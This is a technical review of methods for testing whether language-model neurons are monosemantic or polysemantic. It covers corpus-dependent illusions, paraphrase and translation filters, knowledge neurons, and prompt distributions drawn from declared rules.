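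The score depends much more on which LLM writes the test texts than on which writes the descriptions. With three open models in place of Gemini for the descriptions, the best description scored between 79% and 85%. Changing the LLM for the test texts lowered the score from 85% with Gemini to 71% with DeepSeek R1, 61% with Phi-4 and 58% with Qwen3 32B. The confidence interval for the last figure runs from 46% to 69%, which includes chance. PRISM's best description still beat the single-description method with every LLM, so its lead is more reliable than the absolute scores.

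In a small study, seven people described the clusters for eight neurons or SAE units and rated how similar their descriptions were. Their ratings broadly agreed with PRISM's scores. For example, one GPT-2 XL neuron had a PRISM score of 0.38 and a human rating of 0.40. But the participants saw the same clusters as Gemini, so their agreement supports the labelling and scoring but not the clustering. It also doesn't answer the objection about unnamed concepts, because both people and LLMs had to describe each cluster in ordinary language.

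### Verdicts from a single corpus

All of these methods depend on which texts the researcher runs through the model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early example of this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using several datasets. Neuron 221 seemed to encode a single concept in each of three datasets, but a different concept each time, so a researcher with only one of these datasets could have mistakenly reported that the neuron was monosemantic. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

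The "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied are coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for a special token at the start of the input, not units of an MLP's hidden layer. The change-of-basis objection is therefore stronger here, and random directions showed the same illusion. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to common datasets covering only narrow slices of possible English. The two causes can work together. If similar sentences have similar vectors, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble one another. A different dataset will have a different group of similar sentences at the far end, so the direction will seem to have a different meaning.

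A finding of monosemanticity in one corpus is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of text. Zhang and Wang imagine a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain neither about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). On such a sample, the description "fires on Socrates" would get a perfect score because it would correctly predict that the unit never fires. Selecting texts with high activation avoids this problem, but in a philosophy corpus it would still find Socrates and miss Los Angeles.

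A finding of polysemanticity is more robust in one respect, because adding text cannot remove a trigger already found. But more text can reveal what the triggers have in common. In a corpus of sports news, a neuron that responds to Canada might seem to represent hockey and Toronto as separate concepts, and only text about Canadian politics or geography would show the connection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. This helps most when the datasets differ in subject and style, because two collections of sports news could hide the same connection. PRISM takes all its high-activation texts from one web corpus, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well it covers rare patterns and other kinds of text. A neuron that looks monosemantic in that corpus could still have a second trigger in other text, such as medieval poetry.

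## How the paraphrase test works

Running a model on more varied text can uncover more of a neuron's triggers, but it does not show whether the neuron responds to a text's subject or to its phrasing. To separate the two, researchers use the paraphrase test. They look for neurons that recur across several wordings of one concept, then check whether the same neurons recur for another concept.

### The procedure

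The test has four steps:

1. Write several wordings for each concept, as different from one another as the meaning allows.
2. Run the model on each wording and select the neurons that respond most, for example the 20 with the highest attribution scores.
3. For each concept, keep the neurons that appear in the selections for a set share of its wordings, such as four out of five.
4. Count how many neurons two concepts' kept sets have in common. Compare this with the number expected by chance and with the number that other unrelated concepts share.

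Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced this kind of filter for facts in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They expect every wording of a fact to involve the neurons that express it, and neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words to drop out if the wordings are diverse enough. Either expectation can be wrong. A model may recall one fact through different neurons depending on the wording, so the filter would discard neurons that matter. Wordings of a fact also always share something besides the fact, even if it is just the subject's name, and neurons that respond to that can pass the filter.

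The share in step 3 is a compromise. If a neuron has to appear for every wording, one awkward wording can eliminate it. If it has to appear for only half of them, a neuron that detects a word found in half the wordings will pass.

Some researchers set no minimum. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) takes the top 20 neurons for each prompt (the text given to the model), then keeps the 20 that occur most often across all prompts for a relation, such as "capital of". This always yields 20 neurons, even if each occurs for only a few prompts, so it can hide that different wordings have different top neurons.

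### The four possible outcomes

Agreement within a concept is the average overlap between the neurons selected for two wordings of that concept, and agreement between concepts is the same average for wordings of two different concepts. Researchers should measure both before filtering, because the filter removes the neurons on which the wordings disagree.

| Agreement within each concept | Agreement between concepts | Likely explanation |
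| --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Some neurons recur for both concepts and may be polysemantic |
| High | Low | Each concept has its own neurons |
| Low | High | The neurons follow wording or format that the concepts share |
| Low | Low | Neither concept has a stable set of neurons at this threshold |

The results support polysemanticity only if both kinds of agreement are high and the shared neurons are among those that recur within each concept. Step 4 therefore compares the kept sets.

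High agreement within each of two concepts and low agreement between them is evidence that those two concepts have separate neurons, but it does not show that any of these neurons is monosemantic.

Low agreement within concepts and high agreement between them mostly arises when both concepts appear in the same sentence frames. Suppose a researcher puts each of two concepts into the same five frames, and each frame activates its own set of 20 neurons regardless of the concept. Two sentences with the same frame then share all 20 neurons, while two sentences about the same concept share none because their frames differ. Only 5 of the 25 sentence pairs across the two concepts have matching frames, so the average over all 25 is only 4 shared neurons out of 20. It therefore helps to compare the pairs with matching frames separately.

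If agreement is low everywhere, the test is inconclusive. The model may use different neurons for different wordings, or the concept may involve so many neurons in the layer that each top 20 is a different sample of them.

### An invented example

Take two unrelated facts: the capital of Peru is Lima, and Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. A researcher writes five wordings for each and stops before the answer:

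| Peru's capital | Marie Curie's birthplace |
| --- | --- |
| The capital of Peru is | The birthplace of Marie Curie is |
| Peru's capital city is | Marie Curie's city of birth is |
| Peru's seat of government is | The city where Marie Curie was born is |
| The city from which Peru is governed is | Marie Curie's native city is |
| The name of Peru's capital is | The place where Marie Curie came into the world is |

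For each wording, the researcher computes attribution scores at the last token for the 3,072 neurons of one layer and selects the 20 highest-scoring neurons. Suppose that 8 neurons appear in at least four of the five selections for Peru, 10 appear that often for Curie, and 3 are in both sets. These results are hypothetical, but the chance levels are real.

If neurons were selected at random, the expected number appearing in at least four of the five selections would be about 0.00003. Even one such neuron would be surprising, so agreement within each fact is high. Two random sets of 8 and 10 neurons would share about 0.03 neurons on average (8 × 10 / 3,072) and would share three or more about once in 700,000 cases, so agreement between the facts is also far above chance.

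The result rules out coincidence and most single words as explanations. "Capital" and "city" each occur in at most three wordings of either fact, so a neuron that responds only to one of these words would not pass the filter. The only words that occur in at least four wordings of a fact are its subject's name and "is".

The three shared neurons may still be responding only to the token "is", because all ten wordings end in it and the researcher computed the scores there. Adding wordings with other endings, such as "Peru is governed from the city of", would test this.

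Every wording in the test is an unfinished statement about a named subject, so a neuron might also be responding to that sentence type, whatever the topic. The researcher could check this by adding questions, headlines or lines from a quiz.

Both answers are also cities. A neuron that makes city names more likely would appear for both facts while serving only one function, so premise 5 would fail. The researcher could check this with facts that have other kinds of answers, such as the year in which Peru became independent. If the three neurons don't appear for those facts but do appear for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, they probably have more to do with cities than with Peru or Curie.

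Random sets are too easy a baseline because Balogh found a fixed group of high-scoring neurons. The researcher should also run the same test on, say, 20 other unrelated facts. If most pairs of facts share about three neurons, the overlap between Peru and Curie is unremarkable.

### Knowledge neurons and integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues applied the procedure to facts in the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined the neurons at the blank. They called the neurons they found "knowledge neurons."

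Their attribution score uses a method called integrated gradients. Let a be a neuron's actual activation on a prompt, and let P(v) be the probability that BERT gives the correct answer when someone sets the neuron to v. The score is

Attr = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt,

where P′ is the slope of P. In other words, the method raises the neuron from zero to its actual value, averages the slope of the answer's probability along the way, and multiplies the average by the activation. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 equal steps.

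Using only the slope at the actual activation can miss important neurons. Suppose that raising a neuron from 0 to 2 raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.1 to 0.6, and that raising it further has no effect. At an actual activation of 4, the slope is zero, so activation times slope is also zero. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.125, which gives a score of 4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

This is also how much probability the model would lose if the neuron were zero. The integral equals P(a) − P(0) as long as only one neuron varies. Dai and colleagues probably varied many neurons together, because they report 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and treating all 36,864 neurons separately would have required about 6.6 million slope calculations in that time. When neurons vary together, their scores divide up the effect of the whole group, so one neuron's score may differ from the effect of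 zeroing that neuron alone.

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. For each fact, they then kept only the neurons that passed this threshold on more than a set share of its prompts. The share started at 70%, and they adjusted it for each relation, 5 percentage points at a time, until the average number of neurons per fact was between 2 and 5. The small number of knowledge neurons per fact therefore reflects the range they chose and is weak evidence of how many neurons BERT uses.

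### Filtering with ParaRel

The paraphrases came from ParaRel, a dataset of 328 English sentence templates for 38 relations. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset to test whether models give the same answer when a question's wording changes. The templates for membership include "[X] is a member of [Y]", "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]" and "[X] is affiliated with [Y]".

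Elazar and colleagues found that the answers were often inconsistent across paraphrases, so two wordings in the paraphrase test that mean the same thing to a person may lead the model to different answers. Dai and colleagues score each neuron by its effect on the correct answer, even when the model prefers a wrong one.

Dai and colleagues used the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave them 253,448 prompts for 27,738 facts. They also ran the whole procedure with plain activation in place of the attribution score:

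| Average number of neurons | Attribution score | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |

With attribution scores, two facts with different relations share an average of 0.09 neurons, so at most 9% of these pairs have any neuron in common. This is still far more than the 0.0005 neurons that two random sets of about four would share, so there may be some real polysemanticity among the pairs that do share neurons.

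Facts with the same relation share more than one neuron on average. That is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because the capital of Ireland and the capital of Peru both fall under the broader concept of a capital. The two facts also have the same kind of answer, and their prompts come from the same templates.

With activation, nearly half of a fact's neurons recur for facts with other relations. A researcher who had only these figures might report that polysemanticity is widespread. Another test by Dai and colleagues makes a general function more likely. They collected web texts for each fact and measured the average activation of its neurons:

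| Text | Neurons chosen by attribution | Neurons chosen by activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Contains subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by activation are almost as active on random text as on text about the fact. They passed the paraphrase test because a neuron that fires on nearly everything also fires on every paraphrase. The test can remove neurons that depend on a particular wording, but removing general-purpose neurons also requires a good attribution score or a comparison with other concepts.

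The neurons chosen by attribution are much more selective, but they may not respond to the facts themselves. Dai and colleagues blanked out the answer in texts that contained both subject and answer, and random words in the other texts. A neuron that fires whenever a name belongs in the blank would produce a similar difference between the two sets of texts.

In one example, the two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence describing Dublin as the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. Mentioning Dublin and Ireland was not enough to activate them strongly. But the two sentences with the highest activation both contain the word "capital", so the neurons may depend on that word or a small group of similar ones.

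### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues then set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31%. The same interventions on neurons chosen by activation changed the probability by less than 2%. The attribution score estimates this kind of effect, so the result mostly confirms that the estimate works.

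In a further experiment, they tried to erase whole relations. They found the knowledge neurons for all facts with a given relation, took the 20 that occurred most often, and set these neurons' output columns to zero. The neurons could still activate, but they no longer added anything to the residual stream. The table gives BERT's perplexity (higher is worse) before and after:

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Perplexity on other relations |
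| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

The damage is mainly to the erased relation, which is hard to explain if the 20 neurons serve all relations equally. But BERT was already very bad at predicting places of birth and occupations, so there was little knowledge to erase. A perplexity of 1,450 is roughly equivalent to choosing at random among 1,450 words.

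The last column is also an average over many relations. Erasing work location might barely affect most of them but badly damage one, such as place of birth, which also has cities as answers. Some of the 20 neurons could therefore serve both relations even with an average rise of 10%. Checking this would require the results for each relation and the effect of each neuron.

Shared neurons made it harder to edit single facts. Before replacing one answer with another, Dai and colleagues excluded neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, to limit damage to those facts. The new answer then became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) questions whether such neurons store facts.

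### Neurons for entities and for relations

Every paraphrase of "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" refers to Ireland, concerns a capital and has Dublin as its answer. A neuron that recurs across the paraphrases could represent any of these three things rather than the whole fact. A researcher has to vary them separately to find out which.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, kept the entity fixed and varied what the text asks about it, with phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". A neuron for a single fact about Trump should drop out, while a neuron for Trump himself should remain. They read each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Then they ranked all MLP neurons by

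(mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

which is high when a neuron's activation is both unusual and steady across the phrases.

In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities. Dai and colleagues had found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers. The two studies used different models, but they also looked at different steps, since a model has to recognise an entity before it can recall a fact about it.

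Yona and colleagues also multiplied each top neuron's activation by negative numbers. For 131 of the 200 entities, this impaired recall of facts about the entity without much effect on other facts. The evidence was weaker in the six other models they tested.

They report using only two prompts per entity and acknowledge that this can make the results unstable. The formula makes the problem worse. A neuron with z-values of 1.000 and 1.001 scores over 1,000 because the two values are almost equal, while a much more active neuron with values of 10 and 12 scores only about 100. More prompts would make such chance matches rarer.

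Some entities have the same top neuron. In layer 2, neuron 10473 is the top neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and neuron 17460 is the top neuron for both Troy and Helen of Troy. A city and a woman from Greek legend are distinct concepts, but both names end in "Troy", where Yona and colleagues read the activations. The word "is" causes the same problem in the invented example.

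However, the last word does not always determine the top neuron. Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons, as do New York and New York City. Reading the activations a few tokens after the name, or using text that refers to Helen without mentioning Troy, would help show whether the shared neuron responds to both concepts or only to the word "Troy".

*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar problem for relations. Two relations might appear to share neurons because their test facts have the same subjects, for instance if prompts about birthplaces and occupations name the same people. The paper concludes that shared subjects do not fully explain the overlap. It also finds that the number of relevant neurons varies by relation, and that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons are identified. Dai and colleagues had tuned their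 threshold to give every relation a similar number of neurons, which would hide this variation.

Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025), in *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, apply the distinction to knowledge neurons. They point out that completing "The capital of France is" requires the concepts of France and Paris, the relation between them, and a grasp of the prompt's structure and language. They studied knowledge neurons in BERT and three more recent families of models, OPT, Llama and Gemma, and found that some encode concepts at the level of entities, while others have a less transparent role that Guerin and colleagues describe as more polysemantic.

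So not every neuron that passes the filter represents a single fact. This is consistent with some recurring neurons serving several concepts, but a neuron's role can be unclear for other reasons. For example, a neuron that responds to the structure of a fill-in-the-blank prompt would recur in prompts about Peru and Curie, and would look polysemantic to someone who expected it to represent an entity or a relation.

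### What translation adds

English paraphrases tend to reuse words, especially short ones such as "is" and "of". Translation replaces nearly all of them, and often changes the word order and sometimes the script. A neuron that recurs for both "The capital of Peru is" and its Chinese translation is therefore unlikely to depend on the English word "capital".

Guerin and colleagues built Multi-ParaRel, which extends ParaRel with parallel prompts and paraphrases in ten languages. They found knowledge neurons that recur across languages, some across all ten, and inferred that the models have a retrieval system partly independent of language. They also tried prompts from AutoPrompt, which searches for strings of tokens that elicit the right answer, whether or not a person could read them. These prompts vary the wording even more than translation does.

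Translation keeps the subject, the kind of answer and the fill-in-the-blank format the same, so a neuron that promotes city names could pass in all ten languages. Related languages may also share words. For example, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, translated short descriptions of terms such as "Author" from English into French and Chinese. One description contains the word "contribution", which is the same in French.

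O'Reilly and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that check a translation filter against known answers, though they studied sparse autoencoder units rather than neurons. They ran each description through Gemma 2B and a sparse autoencoder and kept only the units that were active for both the English text and its translation. Then they measured how well the similarity between two terms' units predicted whether human-made reference data listed the terms as equivalent. For brief descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.09 with English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. For longer descriptions, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese.

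The filter helped, though the reference data had only 174 matching pairs. The units that remained did not have obvious meanings. For one description of "Author", three units remained after the Chinese translation, and their automatic labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The labels may be wrong, but if they are right, units can recur across languages even when they are unrelated to authors.

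Comparing languages also requires thresholds that account for differences in their scores. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) keeps only neurons that pass the threshold in every language, but adjusts that threshold for each language because attribution scores differ considerably between them. With a single threshold, a neuron could fail in one language only because all scores in that language are low. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) adapts integrated gradients to several languages and checks the resulting neurons by manipulating them.

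With a low threshold, a neuron can instead be counted as shared just because it fires on most text. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (*Sharing Matters*, 2024) ran the same inputs in ten languages through several models and called a neuron "all-shared" for an input if its activation at the last token was above zero in every language. A neuron that fires on 95% of all text would meet this condition about 60% of the time by chance (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), whatever the input meant.

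Wang and colleagues also sorted the remaining neurons into those active in some languages, in one language or in none. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category from one fact to another. A neuron that is active across languages for Peru's capital may therefore be active only in English for Curie's birthplace, so researchers have to repeat the translation check for each concept.

Failing the check does not prove that a neuron responds to wording. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, found that a model can answer a question correctly in two languages without using a shared representation, particularly if the languages have different scripts. A neuron that recurs in English but not in Chinese might detect English words or help recall the fact only when the question is in English. New English paraphrases that avoid the original words can help distinguish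 these cases.

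## When paraphrases of one concept lead to different neurons

Many facts fail the paraphrase test because different wordings of the same fact select different neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons for several wordings of each fact. For 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B, over 90% of the selected neurons appeared for only one wording. If each wording really uses its own neurons, a neuron said to respond to Peru's capital responds at best to some sentences about it. A neuron shared by two sentences about different facts also need not serve both facts.

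### Measuring agreement across wordings

Chen and colleagues used 27,610 facts from ParaRel and three models: GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave each fact a consistency score:

CS = (neurons selected for at least two wordings) / (neurons selected for at least one wording).

They classed a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. In one example, two wordings of the fact that Suleiman I was a shah strongly activate much the same neurons, while two wordings of the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor activate different ones. Both facts belong to the same relation (holding a position), so the relation does not explain the difference.

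They repeated the analysis with three locating methods and a second threshold, which an algorithm sets where it best splits the scores into two groups. The first two columns of figures give the share of facts that all three methods class as inconsistent. The last two give average scores for Dai and colleagues' method at the 0.1 threshold.

| Model | Inconsistent, threshold 0.1 | Inconsistent, automatic threshold | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
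| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 42% | 53% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 70% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Inconsistency seems to increase from Llama 2 to Llama 3 with the fixed threshold, but not with the automatic one. Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but this adds nothing because they used that score to separate the two groups. The average scores show that even for the "consistent" facts, about 80% of the selected neurons appear for only one wording.

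The score measures how much of the selection recurs, while the paraphrase test checks whether any particular neuron does, so a fact with a low score can still have neurons that recur. Suppose a fact has five wordings, each with eight selected neurons. If two neurons appear for all five wordings and the other six are different each time, the score is 2/32, or about 0.06. The fact counts as inconsistent even though two of its neurons pass the strictest possible paraphrase filter. If instead every selected neuron appears for exactly two wordings, the score is a perfect 1, but no neuron appears for four out of five.

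These scores are much higher than chance would produce. If eight wordings each selected ten neurons at random from the 36,864 in GPT-2 small, the average score would be about 0.001. The wordings of inconsistent facts therefore probably share some neurons, though this could be because they contain the same name.

### Erasing the neurons for one wording

To test whether the differences affect the model's answers, Chen and colleagues erased the selected neurons by setting their MLP weights to zero. They erased either the neurons selected for a single wording or those selected for all wordings together. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The first two scores measure how well the erasure worked, and the third measures how well answers to unrelated questions survived. All three run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

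| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | For one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | For all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | For all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | With high, steady scores | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

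For inconsistent facts, erasing one wording's neurons had some effect on that wording but almost none on the others (0.04). GPT-2 showed the same pattern: the effect was 0.50 on the same wording and 0.09 on the others. This is better evidence than the consistency scores because it depends on what the model does after the erasure, not only on which neurons a method selects.

Erasing the neurons for all wordings affected the other wordings too, but it doubled the model's perplexity. Chen and colleagues take this as a further sign that the fact has no fixed set of neurons. But when wordings share few neurons, the combined set is large, and erasing many neurons harms the model regardless of what they represent. To separate the two effects, one would have to erase the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

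Chen and colleagues conclude that, for inconsistent facts, knowledge neurons belong to the query rather than the fact. They call this the query localization assumption, which also holds that attention selects the neurons for each query. When they suppressed a query's highest attention scores, the activations of that query's neurons fell, while those of other wordings' neurons and of random neurons changed little. Some effect of this kind is expected, since MLP neurons depend on attention for information about earlier words.

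The last row of the table counts against the stronger reading of their conclusion. For this row, they chose neurons by

0.7 × (mean score across wordings) − 0.3 × (standard deviation across wordings).

A neuron that scores 1 for one of five wordings and 0 for the others gets 0.02, while one that scores 0.5 for all five gets 0.35. The formula therefore favors neurons that matter across paraphrases. Erasing the neurons it selected worked as well on other wordings of inconsistent facts (0.30) as erasing one wording's neurons did for consistent facts, with little damage elsewhere. This suggests that many inconsistent facts have some neurons that matter across wordings and a larger number that matter for only one.

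### Noise in the locating method

Some of the disagreement may come from the methods rather than the model. The three methods Chen and colleagues used are all versions of integrated gradients, so agreement among the methods does not rule out a shared error.

*Query Circuits* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that the search method can cause such differences. A circuit is a set of a model's components and the connections between them that reproduces the model's behaviour on some input. The paper reports that a circuit found on a prompt may fail to reproduce the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit found on a paraphrase succeeds. If the model handled each wording by a separate mechanism, we would expect the circuit found on the prompt itself to work best. The paper attributes the failures to noise in the gradients and to scoring each connection separately, which ignores their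 combined effects. It compares the search to a lottery, with each paraphrase giving another chance to find a circuit that works.

Noise is unlikely to fully explain why paraphrases lead to different neurons. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares variation from drawing new examples with variation from rephrasing them. Better scoring reduces the variation from new examples, but the variation from rephrasing is hard to reduce, which the paper suggests is a sign that a single circuit might not cover a whole task.

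The same paper suggests defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. This could be useful for steering a model, but defining a concept similarly would make the paraphrase test pointless, because two wordings with different neurons would express different concepts by definition and no concept could fail it.

A simpler precaution is to measure the noise directly by making a trivial change to a prompt, such as adding a line of unrelated text before it, and locating the neurons again. If the selected neurons differ as much as they do between paraphrases, the test provides no evidence of an effect specific to paraphrasing.

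How well the model learned the fact may matter too. Chen and colleagues speculate that facts learned well during training tend to be the consistent ones. A model that learned little about Christoph Ahlhaus may guess "mayor" in a different way for each wording.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Even with a perfect locating method, paraphrases could lead to different neurons because the model has more than one way to recall a fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* introduced the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for separate sets of neurons that store the same fact. Unlike mere copies, these sets also help store other facts. The term comes from biology, where degeneracy means that different structures can perform the same function.

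The first version of the idea allowed only pairs of neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed this limit and studied GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They grouped a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the groups that could produce the right answer on their own. Their definition requires two things:

- With any one group active, the answer is about as probable as with all of them active.
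- With every group suppressed, the answer is much less probable.

To test this, they suppressed the groups one after another. The answer's probability fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained, and by roughly 40% to 60% once they had suppressed every group. The smaller drop is partly due to how they selected the groups, since each had to suffice on its own. The larger drop shows that the groups matter jointly, although the model often retained a good part of the answer's probability without any of them.

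A sudden drop does not require two complete copies of the fact. Suppose two groups of neurons each add 3 to the log-odds of the answer, log(p/(1 − p)), which would otherwise be zero:

| Active groups | Log-odds | Probability of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 6 | 99.8% |
| One | 3 | 95.3% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% |

Suppressing one group lowers the probability by less than 5%, while suppressing both lowers it by half. Yet the groups' contributions are additive, and each might supply different evidence. For example, one could respond to the subject's name and the other to the kind of answer the sentence requires.

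Chen and colleagues also corrupted questions by replacing, adding or deleting a word. This normally made the answer only slightly less probable. When they suppressed the degenerate neurons, corrupting a question lowered the answer's probability by about 30% to 50%. This suggests that having several groups of neurons helps the model cope with unusual input, as one would expect if different phrasings relied on different groups.

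The claim that each group also stores other facts has less support. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a fact about the dominant variant of COVID-19, whose two groups of neurons also store the capitals of China and the United States. But suppressing a fact's groups and testing the model only on that fact cannot show what else the groups store.

If the claim is right, one concept can have many locations while one location serves many concepts. The two are compatible because the relation between concepts and neurons can be many-to-many. Take this invented case, in which the numbers stand for neurons and the wordings in each column have the same sentence frame:

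| Fact | First frame | Second frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peru's capital | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Curie's birthplace | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Neurons 1 and 3 each contribute to both facts. A shared frame does not explain this, because each neuron appears with a different frame for each fact. But no neuron appears for both wordings of either fact, so a paraphrase filter that keeps only neurons found with both wordings would discard all six. The researcher would find no shared neurons and might wrongly conclude that the facts are separate.

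### Natural and machine-generated prompts

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), an older experiment, went further by including prompts with no readable meaning. It compared three kinds of prompt for the same facts in two OPT models from Meta: sentences written by people, strings of tokens found by AutoPrompt, and sequences of vectors that correspond to no tokens. One AutoPrompt string for naming a continent, placed after the subject, was "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". The smaller model answered correctly 29.5% of the time with the natural prompts, 43.4% with the token strings and 54.9% with the vectors.

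Kervadec and colleagues counted a neuron as active for a template if its activation was above zero for more than 20% of subjects, then computed the Jaccard overlap between templates' sets of active neurons. Templates of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66%, and templates of different kinds by 13% to 26%. The lower range may be no higher than chance, since random sets that each cover 30% of the neurons overlap by about 18%.

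For pairs of natural prompts, the model's answers agreed more often when neuron overlap was higher (a correlation of 0.66 in the smaller model). When one prompt was natural and the other machine-generated, the correlation was close to zero in most cases. Two prompts can therefore lead to the same answer through largely different neurons. But AutoPrompt optimizes its prompts for the answer rather than the meaning, so they are not paraphrases, and the low overlap does not show that a concept lacks stable neurons in ordinary text.

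### Prompts drawn from a declared distribution

Handwritten paraphrases have two weaknesses that more careful counting cannot fix. Nobody knows what population of sentences they represent, and five or ten are too few to estimate well how much the result would change with another set. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) addresses both problems by generating the prompts at random from a written list of rules.

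Wilam's concepts are pieces of the programming language Python, such as the *for* loop, which repeats a block of instructions. He tested them on OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code with 147,456 MLP neurons. For each construct, the method draws three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its normal role. Everything around it, such as variable names, nesting and nearby code, varies at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files.
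- Set B contains the same token in another role, for example the word "for" inside a comment or a piece of quoted text.
- Set C is ordinary code, which shows how active each neuron usually is at that kind of position.

Let x be a neuron's activation at the construct's first token, and let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of its activation at similar positions in set C. The neuron's entry in the construct's profile is

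(mean of z over A) − (mean of z over B), where z = (x − μ₀)/σ₀.

If z averages 3 on *for* loops and 1 on the word "for" elsewhere, the entry is 2. A neuron that responds only to the word has an entry of zero, because its activation is the same in both sets.

Wilam then redraws sets A and B and compares the two profiles. He uses the distance between them as a unit of noise, so that he can state any other difference between profiles as a multiple of it. For 188 constructs, the median cosine between the two profiles was 0.986.

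Two further checks test whether the profiles could arise from the arithmetic alone. The first shuffles the labels A and B, which should remove any real difference between the sets. The actual profiles were at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The second treats two halves of a single set as A and B, and the actual profiles were at least 6 times as large as the 95th percentile of the resulting profiles. All 31 constructs tested passed both checks.

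The method also needs dozens of prompts to give a stable result. Each set contained 720 prompts per draw. The median construct needed 56 prompts to come within a cosine of 0.99 of the full profile, and none needed fewer than 24. ParaRel, by comparison, averages between eight and nine templates per relation. Facts may need fewer or more prompts than Python constructs, so a handful may not be enough.

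Even so, the two draws agree so well partly because they share the same eight basic structures for each construct and differ only in the surroundings. This is more like replacing the names in a sentence than rewriting it. When Wilam changed the proportions of the different surroundings, the profile moved by a median of 2.34 noise units. As with circuits, redrawing prompts from the same population changes little, but changing the population changes more.

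The control set is imperfect too. For eight constructs that contain blocks of other code, including the *for* loop and the *with* statement, sets A and B differed in the code near the target token by more than the design allowed. Correcting this moved the *for* profile by 2.95 noise units and the *with* profile by 5.5.

Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries a construct's carriers. The word "for" is one token at the start of a line and a different token when indented, although the loop works the same way in both places. The two versions shared 49% of their carriers, compared with about 84% for two draws of the same version and 5% for random sets.

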